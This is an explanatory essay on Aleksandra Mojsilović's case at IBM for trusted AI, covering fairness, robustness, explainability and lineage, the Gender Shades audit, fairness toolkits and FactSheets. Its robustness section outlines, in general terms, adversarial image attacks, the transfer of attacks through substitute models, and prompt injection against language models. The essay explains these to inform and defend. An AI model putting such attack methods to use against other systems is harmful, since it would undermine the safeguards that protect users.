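# Aleksandra Mojsilović's public case for trusted AI: fairness, robustness, explainability and lineage

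## Mojsilović's work at IBM and the problem of trust before August 2018

Aleksandra (Saška) Mojsilović is a Serbian-American computer scientist, born in Belgrade in 1968, who worked at IBM Research from 2000 to 2023 and led its work on trustworthy AI. In posts, essays and interviews, mostly from 2018 to 2020, she argued that people will trust AI only if it is fair, hard to fool, explainable and documented, and that engineers can build these properties into a system and measure them. IBM called such AI "trusted AI." Teams did much of the work behind the argument, and IBM had products to sell, so it matters whether a claim came from Mojsilović, a group of co-authors or the company.

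Mojsilović trained in signal processing, the mathematics of extracting information from measurements such as sounds and images. She earned her doctorate in electrical engineering from the University of Belgrade in 1997 and worked at Bell Laboratories in New Jersey from 1998 to 2000. Her specialty, teaching computers to interpret images, had little commercial appeal at the time. "No one cared about computer vision back then," she told Mohney in *The Dawn of the Age of Data*, an undated interview. So at IBM she joined the mathematics department and built models of the company's own business, for example to predict which clients would buy something and which might end their contracts. In 2014 IBM made her a Fellow, its highest technical rank.

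That same year she led the Ebola Open Data Jam, a volunteer effort to find and catalog public data on the West African epidemic. With Kush Varshney, a machine-learning researcher on her team, she then founded Science for Social Good, which pairs IBM scientists and visiting fellows with charities and public agencies. She and others date its start to 2015, though IBM Research announced it publicly in January 2016, in *Data Science for a Better World*. Mojsilović said of such work in the announcement, "We have a responsibility as people and scientists." The program offered twelve-week fellowships for graduate students and a one-year fellowship for a postdoctoral researcher. IBM staff were to secure the data and agree on the goals with each partner before a fellow arrived.

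Mojsilović sat on the board of one partner, Neighborhood Trust Financial Partners, a charity that advises low-wage workers about money. IBM's scientists used its client records to build predictive models and personalized advice. She told Basul (2019), in *Sibos 2019*, a report from a banking conference, that such projects were "not philanthropy" and belonged at the core of how the industry does business. She also explained why so few of them get past the prototype. A shampoo company has its own money, chemists and knowledge of hair. For a humanitarian problem, foundations and governments have the money, a few rich companies have the AI skills, and the people doing the fieldwork have the knowledge. She knew of no business model that brings them together.

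She made that comparison on a panel at a United Nations summit on AI in Geneva in May 2018. ITU's *Socially Inclusive AI* (2018) is a rough live transcript of the panel. She had called herself "a data junkie" in the Mohney interview, but on the panel she also described a problem with data. People's prejudices get into the data they produce, she said, and an AI system that learns from those data then applies the prejudices on a scale no individual could.

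### What a test score leaves out

Programmers write the rules for conventional software, but a machine-learning model gets its rules from examples. A bank, for example, might have records of 10,000 past loans, listing details such as each borrower's income, debts and employment, and whether the borrower repaid. The model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called weights, that uses these details to predict whether a borrower will repay. Training software starts with arbitrary weights, compares the predictions with what the borrowers did, adjusts the weights to reduce the errors, and repeats this many thousands of times. The finished formula may behave as if it contained a rule such as "refuse people who change jobs often," even though nobody wrote one.

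A formula with enough weights can memorize its examples, so the engineers set aside 2,000 of the loans before training and run the model on them afterwards. The proportion it predicts correctly is its test accuracy. A test accuracy of, say, 92% is useful to know, but the bank could still be in serious trouble.

Say that 1,800 of the test loans went to members of a majority group and 200 to members of a minority. If the model is right about 95% of the majority and 65% of the minority, it gets 1,710 plus 130 loans right, which is 1,840 of 2,000, or 92%. If most of the errors in the smaller group are refusals of people who would have repaid, the bank is doing that group an injustice that the headline figure conceals. (The records have a hole in them too: the bank never learned whether the people it turned away in the past would have repaid, so it cannot fully test for its own old prejudices.)

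Next, a broker discovers that reporting one debt as two smaller ones turns a refusal into an approval, even though the client is just as risky as before. The test did not catch this because nobody was trying to fool the model when the bank collected its records.

Suppose an applicant with a steady job is refused a loan and asks why. The loan officer can see that she scored 0.43 against a cutoff of 0.5, and the engineers can print out the model's weights, but neither gives her a reason she could check or dispute. Two years later, a regulator asks which loans the model was trained on and who selected them, but the engineer who put the file together has left and kept no notes.

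The four "pillars" of trusted AI that Mojsilović set out later in 2018 (fairness, robustness, explainability and lineage) match these four failures. In Geneva she noted that American rules already forbid using race or gender to decide on credit or insurance. In unregulated applications, she said, everyone depends on the developer to know what fairness means and to imagine what might go wrong, which "is a hard thing to do."

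All of this concerns trustworthiness, meaning whether a system deserves to be relied on. Trust is a person's willingness to rely on it, whether or not it deserves that. Customers may trust the bank's model because 92% sounds good, or refuse to trust a far better one because they have read about a bad one. Engineers can repair a model, but whether anyone then trusts it also depends on what people hear about it and from whom, so a company can raise trust without repairing anything.

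### Gender Shades

One of IBM's own products had a failure of the first sort. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial services, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that label a photographed face male or female. Joy Buolamwini, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, had become suspicious of such programs some years earlier, when several failed to detect a face in photographs of her. By 2018, Timnit Gebru was at Microsoft Research.

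Buolamwini and Gebru first needed better test photographs, because 79.6% of the people in IJB-A, a US government face collection, and 86.2% of those in another established collection had lighter skin. They gathered the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries for their high proportion of women in parliament and for the range of skin color between them. A dermatologist decided each person's skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, a six-step medical classification, and the researchers counted the three lightest types as "lighter" and the other three as "darker." They ran the services on the portraits in April and May 2017 and reported errors for each combination of sex and skin type. The table shows IBM's results alongside the make-up of the new collection and of IJB-A.

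| Group | IBM's error rate | Share of new collection | Share of IJB-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 34.7% | 21.3% | 4.4% |
| Darker-skinned men | 12.0% | 25.0% | 16.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 7.1% | 23.3% | 20.2% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.3% | 30.3% | 59.4% |

IBM's overall error rate of 12.1% is the average of the four group rates, weighted by each group's share of the faces. Darker-skinned women were about a fifth of the faces but accounted for about 61% of the mistakes. With the mix of people in IJB-A, the same four error rates would average about 5%, making the same classifier look more than twice as good. In a real case described in MIT Media Lab's *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems*, researchers at a large American technology company claimed over 97% accuracy for a face-recognition system tested on a collection that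 was more than 77% male and 83% white.

Some of the African portraits were worse photographs, which might have explained the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked at South Africa alone, where the portraits were consistent and the members of parliament varied in skin color. IBM's service still misclassified 33.1% of the darker-skinned women and none of the lighter-skinned women. This makes photo quality a poor explanation for most of the gap, but it does not establish the cause. Buolamwini and Gebru noted that darker skin may go along with face shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the training photographs. They could not check because none of the three companies disclosed what it had trained on, which is the kind of information lineage would provide.

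Buolamwini and Gebru tested only how well systems sorted faces into two sexes, a division they called "reductionist." They did not test whether the systems could recognize a particular person. They used posed official portraits, which are easy to classify, and expected higher error rates on everyday photographs.

### IBM's reply

IBM did not dispute the findings. Ruchir Puri, chief architect of IBM's Watson AI products, told MIT that the company had a new model that used a different, more robust neural network and was trained on "half a million images with balanced types". He said the model had taken eight or nine months to develop and was not specifically a response to the paper, though IBM had checked it against Buolamwini's questions. Jean-François Puget, also of IBM, later blamed the data entirely. In DataIQ's *A way to rectify bias in AI*, he called the service's accuracy for black women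 "a disaster" and said that retraining on more representative photographs had fixed it. But by Puri's account IBM had changed both the network and the data, and nobody outside the company could tell which change had improved the accuracy.

In June 2018, Mojsilović and her colleague John R. Smith promised two datasets for other developers to use in a signed company post, *IBM to release world's largest facial analytics dataset* (Mojsilovic and Smith, 2018). The first would hold over a million annotated faces for training, balanced across countries using location tags. The second would hold 36,000 faces for testing, "equally distributed across all ethnicities, genders, and ages." They called balanced data and freedom from bias critical to achieving trust, and reported a "nearly ten-fold" drop in the error rate of IBM's face service.

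The promise of balance across "all ethnicities" is hard to keep because there is no agreed list of them. Buolamwini and Gebru had avoided ethnic labels because people within one ethnic category vary widely in appearance, and because the categories differ between countries and change over time. The source of the training photographs raised another problem, which better balance does not solve. According to Axios' *IBM releases image data to improve facial recognition AI* (2018), IBM drew the million images from a Flickr collection that was open to research. The people who had posted them to Flickr had no way of knowing that they would be used to train facial analysis.

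The ten-fold claim presumably came from IBM's own rerun of the Gender Shades test on a replica of the photographs, for which it reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, a tenth of the original 34.7%. But IBM had counted only answers in which the classifier's confidence exceeded 99%. When independent auditors ran the original photographs through the new version on August 21, 2018, and counted every answer, it misclassified 16.97% of darker-skinned women. IBM had halved the error rate, but the gap between its best-served and worst-served groups was still almost 17 percentage points, while Microsoft had cut its own gap to 1.5 points. In June 2020 IBM decided to leave the facial recognition business, a decision that Quartz's *Why IBM abandoned its facial recognition program* (2020) traced in part to Gender Shades.

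### Her position, and IBM's interest

In 2018 Mojsilović was head of AI Foundations at IBM Research and still co-director of Science for Social Good, according to O'Reilly's *Aleksandra Mojsilovic* (2018), a conference biography. She did not run the face service. Her department did basic research on machine learning, including how to detect bias in data, in models and in services that outsiders can query but not inspect. Speaking for herself in Geneva, she said that this research was "still in its infancy." That statement fits the audit results better than the post she signed six weeks later, which described IBM as dedicated to delivering services that "are unbiased and explainable."

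Asked in Geneva what private companies would do about exclusion, Mojsilović gave a commercial answer. She said that whether a company will "stay in business" depends on trust, because people will not buy a product they do not trust. (The transcript attributes this answer to another panelist, but the speaker refers to "our large team in IBM research," and Mojsilović was the only panelist from IBM.) Her example was Google Duplex, a program that telephones businesses and makes appointments in a humanlike voice. She found it technically very impressive but thought it had failed to win over the public because Google had not explained how it would be used or made clear that the caller was a bot.

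IBM sold AI to other companies, so its customers had to trust the product, and their own customers had to trust them. Alessandro Curioni, director of IBM's Zurich laboratory, made this sales case to a European standards body in April 2019. In his slides, *Trusted AI for Business*, he said that 60% of companies saw compliance as a barrier because they lacked trust in AI's results. That figure comes from a seller and deserves some caution. The commercial motive does not make Mojsilović's argument wrong, and a company that fears losing customers has a good reason to fix its models. But that reason is only as strong as the customers' ability to notice problems, and buyers of IBM's face service had no published error rates by group until two outside researchers produced them.

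Mojsilović seems to have seen this, because she did not expect developers to manage alone. She told the Geneva audience that bias checkers would become part of the ordinary developer's toolkit, that auditing firms were already starting to examine algorithms, and that services might one day have fairness ratings like the star ratings on phone apps. Such ratings require someone to report what is inside a service and how it performed in tests. She and her IBM colleagues proposed reports of this kind that August, calling them FactSheets.

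## 2018: four pillars and the claim that trust can be engineered

Mojsilović set out the four pillars and introduced the FactSheet in a post on IBM Research's blog in August 2018. She began by complaining that the industry had no consistent way to create, test, train, deploy or evaluate AI services, and no clear view of how people should or should not use them. VentureBeat, a technology news site, quoted the post at length the same day.

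*Can We Trust Artificial Intelligence?*, Bowles's analyst note on the proposal, summarized IBM's definition of each pillar. Fairness means that training data and models are free of bias. Robustness means that nobody can tamper with the system or compromise its training data. Explainability means that users and developers can understand the output. Lineage means that the system comes with details of its "development, deployment, and maintenance," so that auditors can examine it at any point in its life.

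"Just like a physical structure, trust can't be built on one pillar alone," Mojsilović wrote. She argued that people will not trust a fair system that cannot resist attack, or a secure one whose output they cannot understand, so engineers have to strengthen all the pillars together.

She made the argument more fully that October in an essay for The Next Web, *We need to build AI systems we can trust* (2018). The benefits of AI alone will not lead to wide adoption, she argued, because many of its new uses have serious consequences for people, who must be able to trust the output. Accuracy is not enough to earn that trust, yet developers were judging their systems mostly by accuracy and by costs and benefits. She wrote that they should instead define each dimension of trusted AI as a scientific objective, build tools to pursue it, and make those tools part of ordinary development. They should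 then measure and report how the system performs on every dimension. The August post had already argued that progress on fairness or safety "will not be enough" unless developers can also measure and communicate it.

Mojsilović's argument starts with a claim about what people will do, then turns to what engineers should do. Better systems will make the public more trusting only if published measurements change people's minds, and neither piece offers evidence that they do.

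The essay also differs in its fourth item, replacing lineage with safety but keeping fairness, robustness and explainability. She described safety as the confidence people have in a car's brakes or a surgical laser, which comes from testing, experience, standards and consumer education. She suggested that an AI system might require human intervention in a completely new situation. She mentioned documentation only under safety, comparing it to the safety labels on medicines and food.

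For the bank's loan model, lineage would let a regulator find out who compiled the file of past loans. Safety would mean referring an applicant unlike anyone in that file to a human loan officer. A bank could easily have one without the other. A label also contains less information than an audit trail, since it describes what a product can do but omits most of how it was made. By April 2019 IBM was listing a third candidate, transparency, under the question "Is it accountable?" The list looks like a convenient way of grouping research programs, and Mojsilović did not derive it from evidence about what makes people trust machines. That does not undermine the engineering, but it weakens the claim that every pillar is indispensable.

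### Fairness as a number

The most familiar fairness measure, the disparate impact ratio, divides the rate at which a disadvantaged group gets the good outcome by the rate for the advantaged group. Suppose the loan model approves 60 of 100 majority applicants and 36 of 100 minority applicants. The ratio is 0.36 / 0.60 = 0.6, where 1 would mean equal rates.

The usual threshold is 0.8, which comes from American guidelines on hiring. Under the "four-fifths rule" in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The bank could reach 0.8 by approving 12 more minority applicants. It could also get there by refusing 15 more majority applicants, which would help nobody. (In law, a bad ratio only opens the question, because a lender can defend a practice that has a legitimate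 business reason.)

For this pillar, IBM released AI Fairness 360, a free software toolkit that a team in the United States and India built as a summer project. *AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018), which Mojsilović wrote with 17 others, describes the toolkit. The first release had 71 measures of bias and nine methods for reducing it. Some methods change the training data, some change how the model learns, and some change the model's decisions afterwards. The last kind suits a company that has bought a model and cannot access its inner workings.

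One of the methods, reweighing, is simple enough to do by hand. Say the training records have the same imbalance as before, with 60 good outcomes out of 100 in one group and 36 out of 100 in the other. Overall, 96 of the 200 outcomes are good, or 48%. If outcomes had nothing to do with group, each group would have 48 good and 52 bad. Reweighing divides these expected numbers by the actual ones to get the weights.

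| Training records | Actual number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, good outcome | 60 | 0.80 | 48 |
| Majority, bad outcome | 40 | 1.30 | 52 |
| Minority, good outcome | 36 | 1.33 | 48 |
| Minority, bad outcome | 64 | 0.81 | 52 |

During training, a mistake about a minority applicant with a good outcome now counts a third more than before, and the weighted data have a ratio of 1. The finished model's decisions may still be unequal, because a detail such as an address can indicate which group an applicant belongs to.

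Bellamy and colleagues tested the methods on three public datasets, covering income, credit and repeat offending. On the income data, reweighing made predictions noticeably fairer by their measures with little loss of accuracy. A method that changes the model's least certain predictions in favor of the disadvantaged group improved fairness substantially but significantly reduced accuracy, and two others had little effect. The results on the credit data, which had only 1,000 records, were much less certain. Engineers in 2018 could therefore reduce a measured bias, sometimes without losing much accuracy, but which method worked depended on the data.

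IBM had a commercial reason to give the toolkit away. The company released it on the same day as a cloud service that monitors companies' models for bias, according to VentureBeat's *IBM announces cloud service to help businesses detect and mitigate AI bias* (2018). In July 2020 IBM moved the toolkit to LF AI, a foundation that hosts open-source AI projects.

### Robustness as a number

The natural measure of robustness is accuracy under attack, the counterpart of test accuracy. The tester takes inputs with known answers, lets an attacker alter each one within a fixed limit, and counts how many the model still gets right. The loan model judged 1,840 of its 2,000 test loans correctly, or 92%. If an attacker can turn 240 of its correct refusals into approvals by splitting one debt into two, the model gets 1,600 right, and its accuracy under that attack is 80%.

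For images, the limit is usually a maximum change to each pixel, small enough that a person would not notice. An attacker who has the model's weights can calculate whether making each pixel slightly lighter or darker would push the model towards a mistake, then change all the pixels at once. An attacker without the weights can build a substitute model and attack that, since images that fool one model often fool another.

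In *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0*, Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues (2018) described IBM's tool for the robustness pillar, a free library of these attacks and defenses against them. Mojsilović was not an author of the paper. The defenses include training the model on altered examples, cleaning up inputs before the model sees them, and trying to detect tampering as it happens. The toolbox also measures robustness by how much an input must change to cause an error, so a larger number means the model is harder to fool.

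A model's accuracy under attack depends on how good the attacker was, whereas the disparate impact ratio is calculated directly from decisions the model has made. A model that scores 80% against today's attack may score 10% against next year's, so the measured accuracy is only an upper limit on how well the model would do against the best possible attacker.

Mojsilović wrote in October 2018 that the field was "approaching a point" where developers could build these defenses into everyday work. Developers got the tools, but the defenses have held up poorly, and there was still no general defense at the start of 2026. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defenses for language models, the systems behind chatbots. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of these defenses, although most had originally been reported to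 allow almost no successful attacks. In December 2025 OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system reads, was unlikely ever to be fully solved. Image classifiers have improved more. By 2025, the best published models in a standard test with small photographs classified roughly three-quarters of the pictures correctly under attack, compared with more than 90% when the pictures were unaltered.

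Mojsilović's demand that developers measure every dimension was much easier to meet for fairness and robustness than for explainability and lineage, which have no comparably obvious metrics. An explanation that satisfies an engineer may be useless to a loan applicant, and the number of completed forms is weak evidence of their quality. Slides that IBM showed at an LF AI event listed an open-source toolkit each for fairness, robustness and explainability, and marked another, evidently for lineage, as still "in the works."

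### When fairness measures conflict

Better tools cannot remove the conflicts between definitions of fairness, even though it is the pillar with the most measures. Bellamy and colleagues noted that researchers had by then described at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness. They also cited a 2017 proof by Jon Kleinberg and two colleagues that some of the most natural ones cannot all hold at once, except in special cases.

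Suppose that 80 of 100 majority applicants would repay a loan, but only 50 of 100 minority applicants would. In both groups, the model approves 90% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would not. It therefore approves 76 majority applicants, of whom 72 would repay and 4 would not, and 55 minority applicants, of whom 45 would repay and 10 would not.

A reliable applicant has the same 90% chance of approval in either group, which seems fair, but approved borrowers do not repay at the same rate: 95% of those in the majority repay, against 82% in the minority. The disparate impact ratio is 55/76, or 0.72, which fails the four-fifths rule. The table shows what happens to the minority if the bank keeps its majority decisions unchanged and tries to equalize one measure at a time.

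| What the bank equalizes | Minority applicants approved | Reliable minority applicants approved | Approved minority borrowers who repay | Disparate impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chances of applicants who are equally reliable | 55 | 90% | 82% | 0.72 |
| Repayment among approved borrowers | 38 | 72% | 95% | 0.50 |
| Approval rates | 76 | 100% at best | 66% at best | 1.00 |

The reason is algebraic. Let *r* be the share of a group who would repay, *a* the chance that the model approves a reliable applicant, and *b* the chance that it approves an unreliable one. The share of approved borrowers who repay is *ra* / (*ra* + (1 − *r*)*b*). If two groups have the same *a* and *b* but different *r*, this share must differ between them, unless the model never approves a bad loan (*b* = 0). Even a perfect model would approve 80 people from one group and 50 from the other, a ratio of about 0.63.

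ProPublica, a news organization, and Northpointe, a software company, argued about this in 2016, and each was right by its own measure. ProPublica objected that Northpointe's program for predicting repeat offenses wrongly labeled black defendants as high-risk far more often than white ones. Northpointe answered that a high score meant about the same risk of reoffending for both races.

Bellamy and colleagues replied that no single measure suits every context, and that users should choose one based on their expertise and "worldview." The choice often depends on what the user believes about the data. A banker who thinks the repayment gap is real will want equally reliable applicants to have equal chances of approval. One who thinks the gap comes from past mistreatment, such as higher interest rates that pushed minority borrowers into default, has more reason to equalize approval rates.

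A loan manager might still reasonably ask which measure to use. IBM's team faced this question with its own demonstration website. Visitors to early versions had to pick a dataset, a group to protect and a measure. Even people familiar with AI found this overwhelming, so the designers removed most of the choices. *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022) noted that the toolkit often wins praise for its breadth, but a wider choice of measures does not help a user who has no basis for choosing.

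US law used to settle part of this question for lenders. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces fair-lending rules, finalized a rule that ends its use of disparate impact, a test based on effects, under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974. The bureau says the act never allowed such tests. According to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026), lenders will face discrimination claims only where evidence such as emails shows intentional bias. Two civil rights and community groups sued on October 29, according to their lawyers' announcement, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission was also planning to rescind its guidelines on hiring tests, the source of the four-fifths rule, and the National Law Review reported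 a projected date of November 2026.

A test of intent works poorly for machine learning because the loan model can disadvantage a group through a pattern that nobody wrote down or wanted, and no email will record it. The ratio of 0.6 is as easy to calculate as before, but a bank now has less reason to worry about it.

### Whether people wait for trust

The claim that people will not trust a system missing one pillar is sensible as advice not to rely on such a system for serious decisions, but it is a poor prediction. Companies bought IBM's face service while it was misclassifying a third of darker-skinned women, because nobody had published the figures. Mojsilović's own examples of brakes and laser surgery also weaken the prediction, since few drivers or patients could explain how either works. They rely on a record of safe use and on the institutions behind it. Bowles thought that buyers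 of AI relied mostly on something weaker, the "fragile reputation of the supplier."

She repeated the broader claim about adoption in 2019, when IBM released a toolkit for explainability. She told VentureBeat that organizations "will not use or deploy" AI without real confidence in its decisions. A study that IBM commissioned in 2018 gave this some support. It found two-thirds of businesses wary of adopting AI, but their stated worry was legal liability, which can concern a company even if it trusts the system completely.

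Later surveys are evidence against her view. The University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025) covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. It found that 66% used AI regularly but only 46% were willing to trust it, so at least a fifth used AI regularly without being willing to trust it. In the countries also covered by an earlier survey, trust had fallen since 2022 while use had grown. In Stack Overflow's 2025 developer survey, 84% of respondents used AI tools or planned to, but more distrusted the tools' accuracy (46%) than trusted it (33%).

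Saying that anyone who uses a system must trust it in some sense would make the claim true by definition, and it would then predict nothing. A better defense is that programmers can use tools they distrust because they can run the code and see whether it works, whereas a bank waits years to learn whether a borrower repays. Her claim is more plausible for decisions like the bank's, which she mostly wrote about, but these surveys don't test it for such decisions.

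The four pillars also do not specify whose trust matters. A bank decides whether to deploy a lending model, but the model's output affects the applicant. If the bank is satisfied, her distrust will not stop the deployment unless she can take her business elsewhere or complain to someone with power over the bank.

The Open Knowledge Foundation, which campaigns for open information, has objected to describing AI in terms of trust. It argues that nobody talks about a "trustworthy" plane because engineers and legislators find terms such as safety and compliance more useful, and that talk of trustworthy AI draws attention to the tool and away from the people accountable for it. Mojsilović's method addresses the first objection by replacing a vague word with properties an engineer can test. The second is harder to address with a toolkit, because a disparate impact ratio of 0.6 has no effect unless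 someone has the duty to look at it and the authority to hold back the model.

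## 2018 to 2019: lineage and the FactSheet proposal

Someone has to record a bad disparate impact ratio where a buyer or regulator will find it before anyone can act on it. *FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018) proposed a standard document for this purpose. Seven IBM researchers, including Mojsilović, posted the first version in August 2018, the same month as her blog post on the four pillars. By February 2019 the paper had 13 authors, so its arguments are the group's and not hers alone. Arnold and colleagues published it later that year in IBM's research journal.

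The paper defines lineage more precisely than the blog post did. A supplier should be able to establish from its records which version of a service was running on any past date, how often engineers had retrained it and with what data and settings, and how its accuracy and safety had changed. Users, regulators and the people the service affects must be able to audit those records.

A FactSheet would summarize this history along with the service's purpose and test results. The supplier could add results but never remove any, and would issue a new version whenever the service changed. Filling one in by hand is laborious, so Arnold and colleagues expected software to record most of the information while engineers built the service.

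### A supplier's own declaration

The FactSheet is modeled on the supplier's declaration of conformity. A standards body or regulator sets requirements for a product. The supplier tests the product and issues a document that gives "written assurance [and evidence] of conformity to the specified requirements," in the definition Arnold and colleagues quote. Outside laboratories don't have to repeat the tests, and declarations are often voluntary. Companies in telecommunications, transportation and other industries use them.

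The alternative is certification, where an independent body does the testing. Arnold and colleagues looked at how other industries choose between the two. American regulators let makers of many consumer goods vouch for their own products but require an approved laboratory to test children's products. Independent agencies rate corporate bonds, while a company selling shares writes its own prospectus, which a regulator reviews. The authors concluded that compulsory outside checks suit mature industries, where people are confident that meeting the requirements makes a product safe. AI had no such requirements yet, and they feared that imposing outside checks too early might "unnecessarily stifle the development of the industry."

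They also decided that the document should cover a whole AI service, meaning a function that customers call over a network and that may combine several models. One of their examples takes in speech in one language and returns speech in another, using separate models to recognize, translate and pronounce the words. They gave three reasons for documenting the whole service. First, developers who buy it don't work with the models inside. Second, these developers tend to know less about machine learning than the data scientists who built the service, so they need the information in a standard form. Third, the safety of the service doesn't depend only on the safety of each part, because combining the parts can introduce or remove risks.

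Some arithmetic illustrates the last reason. If the speech recognizer transcribes 95% of sentences correctly, and the translator correctly translates 95% of those, only about 90% come out right. A service might do better than that if it asks the speaker to repeat anything the recognizer is unsure of. Separate reports on the two models would not show either result.

Other researchers were proposing documents for individual datasets and models. Timnit Gebru, co-author of Gender Shades, and her colleagues proposed datasheets, which record where a dataset came from, its possible biases and its suggested uses. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a similar document for trained models. A model card gives the model's intended uses and its performance for different groups and combinations of groups, as Gender Shades had reported performance by sex and skin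 type. These documents are compatible, since a FactSheet has a place to attach the datasheet for each dataset.

### How the paper regroups the pillars

The FactSheet's five headings are purpose, basic performance, safety, security and lineage. Fairness and explainability come under safety, and resistance to attack comes under security. Mojsilović named lineage as the fourth pillar in August 2018 and safety in October, and the FactSheet has a heading for each.

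Security concerns deliberate harm, and safety concerns unintended harm. Arnold and colleagues traced much of the unintended harm to a mismatch between a model's training data and the data it ideally should have learned from. One such mismatch is dataset shift. For example, if the bank's model was trained only on records from a boom, it may misjudge borrowers in a recession. Unfairness fits the same pattern if the records reflect past mistreatment and the ideal data would come from a more equitable world. Explainability helps with both problems because a person who can read the model's rules may notice a quirk of the old records before it causes harm.

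The parallel is incomplete because the bank can measure a shift once new borrowers start repaying or defaulting, but it cannot collect data from a fairer world. Somebody has to decide what that world would look like. Arnold and colleagues acknowledged part of this difficulty when they wrote that fairness measures have no thresholds that hold in every context. They also wrote that explainability had no satisfactory quantitative definition and might never get one.

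### The fingerprint example

The online version of the paper ends with completed FactSheets for two invented services. One supplier, Raj Kumar Biometrics Services, checks fingerprints for door locks in call centers. An employee types in an identification number and touches a sensor, and the service compares the print with the one on file. The table gives some of the questions and answers.

| Question | Supplier's answer | What a lock maker learns |
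|---|---|---|
| "Are you aware of possible examples of bias…?" | Yes. Manual laborers and children "will have poorer performance," and people without fingerprints cannot use the service. | The lock is a poor choice for a building site. |
| "Is there any mechanism for redress…?" | "There is no mechanism for redress." | The lock maker must provide another way in. |
| "Are the service outputs explainable and/or interpretable?" | "No." | Nobody can tell an employee why the door stayed shut. |
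| "What is the expected performance on unseen data or data with different distributions?" | "Data from different types of sensors will result in extremely poor performance." | A cheaper type of sensor could ruin the product. |
| "Was this service tested by any third party?" | "No." | All the test results come from the supplier. |
| "How were the models trained?" | "Proprietary." | Nothing. |

A fingerprint matcher scores how similar two prints are and opens the door if the score is above a cutoff. A higher cutoff keeps out more impostors but also rejects more employees. The supplier tested its service on prints from FVC2002, a public collection made for a competition, and reported error rates for several cutoffs.

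| Cutoff | Impostors admitted per 1,000 attempts | Employees refused per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Both error rates equal | 37 | 37 |
| 1% of impostors admitted | 10 | 60 |
| No impostors admitted in the test | 0 | 124 |

A lock maker can see that keeping out every impostor would mean turning away about one employee in eight. But the FactSheet does not give the cutoff the service uses, so the lock maker cannot tell which row applies. The supplier also lists a measure for admitting one impostor in 1,000 but gives no result for it.

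The fairness answer is also weak because it relies on a trial with the supplier's own employees and other office workers in its building, which showed no systematic differences between groups. Few people in an office building do manual labor, so the trial could hardly have detected the problem the supplier admits to elsewhere in the document.

The supplier's answers on lineage are the weakest. It trained on three public collections that it did not vet, and one of them, FVC2002, is also the source of the test prints. It says that it kept the test prints separate, but they may still resemble the training prints more than prints from a call center would. It declines to say how it trained the models or when it last updated them, although it earlier dated the current algorithm to April 2010.

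Arnold and colleagues made up these answers and expected real suppliers to give much more detail, so the gaps do not discredit the format. A buyer who read this FactSheet closely would learn about the manual laborers and the sensors, which an accuracy figure alone would not have shown, and would know what to ask next. *A Methodology for Creating AI FactSheets* (Richards, Piorkowski and colleagues, 2020) reports that IBM's researchers later wrote FactSheets for nearly two dozen real models.

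### Nutrition labels and Energy Star

Mojsilović introduced FactSheets to the public in the August 2018 post, writing that they would describe a product's important characteristics "like nutrition labels for foods or information sheets for appliances." VentureBeat reported her view that they could also give a company a competitive advantage, much as an Energy Star rating does for an efficient appliance. She repeated the food comparison in 2020 in IBM's *Accelerating the Path Towards AI Transparency*, which she wrote with Francesca Rossi, the company's AI ethics leader.

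The comparison works in one respect, since a shopper can use a nutrition label without knowing how a factory makes cereal. But the label is useful because everyone agrees on what a gram of sugar is. Two laboratories testing the same cereal should get nearly the same number, so the shopper can compare boxes.

AI services have no such common measure. One supplier might report 92% accuracy for its loan model and another 90%, but the second model could still be better if its test included harder cases. Arnold and colleagues found no standard way to choose an error measure, to estimate it, or to test how a model performs under dataset shift. A FactSheet also lets a supplier answer "proprietary", which a cereal maker can't do when asked about sugar. Mojsilović and Rossi defended this, writing that a FactSheet is not meant to disclose proprietary information about an algorithm. They also asked governments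 to help build agreement on documentation standards.

Energy Star's record is less encouraging than the comparison implies. In 2010 the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, won approval for most of the fake products it submitted, including a gasoline-powered alarm clock. Even with an agreed measure, suppliers' own claims were unreliable when nobody checked them. The program has required independent certification since 2011.

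### Who chooses the test

Arnold and colleagues wrote that the choice of metrics and testing conditions should not be left to the supplier, because a supplier might pick tests that make its product look good. IBM had shown this risk itself when it reran the Gender Shades test and counted only its classifier's most confident answers.

They proposed defining each measure so precisely that customers could repeat the test themselves, which would make outside testing unnecessary. This is sound in principle, and the invented fingerprint service nearly achieves it because the test prints are public and outsiders can query the service. The approach works less well for the other invented service, which tracks trends on social media, because only customers can check most of its results.

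The larger problem is that the precise definitions did not exist, so the proposed form lets the supplier choose the metrics and only "briefly justify" the choice. The authors had rejected compulsory certification partly because AI had no settled requirements, but without requirements a supplier has nothing to declare conformity to. Until there are standards, a FactSheet is a questionnaire, and Raj Kumar Biometrics can complete it by answering "No" to the questions about explainability and outside testing.

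That still has some value, because customers can see which questions a supplier left blank and have a written record of any false answers. Arnold and colleagues suggested that FactSheets could form the basis of service contracts, which would give customers a remedy if the answers proved false.

### The case for voluntary declarations

Arnold and colleagues wanted FactSheets to be voluntary at first, because suppliers and customers needed time to work out which questions were useful, and early rules might restrict suppliers' freedom to innovate. They expected customers to favor documented services and competitors to feel pressure to follow, so that FactSheets might become a requirement in practice without any law. Certification could come later, probably only for the uses with the highest stakes, regulated business processes and the public sector.

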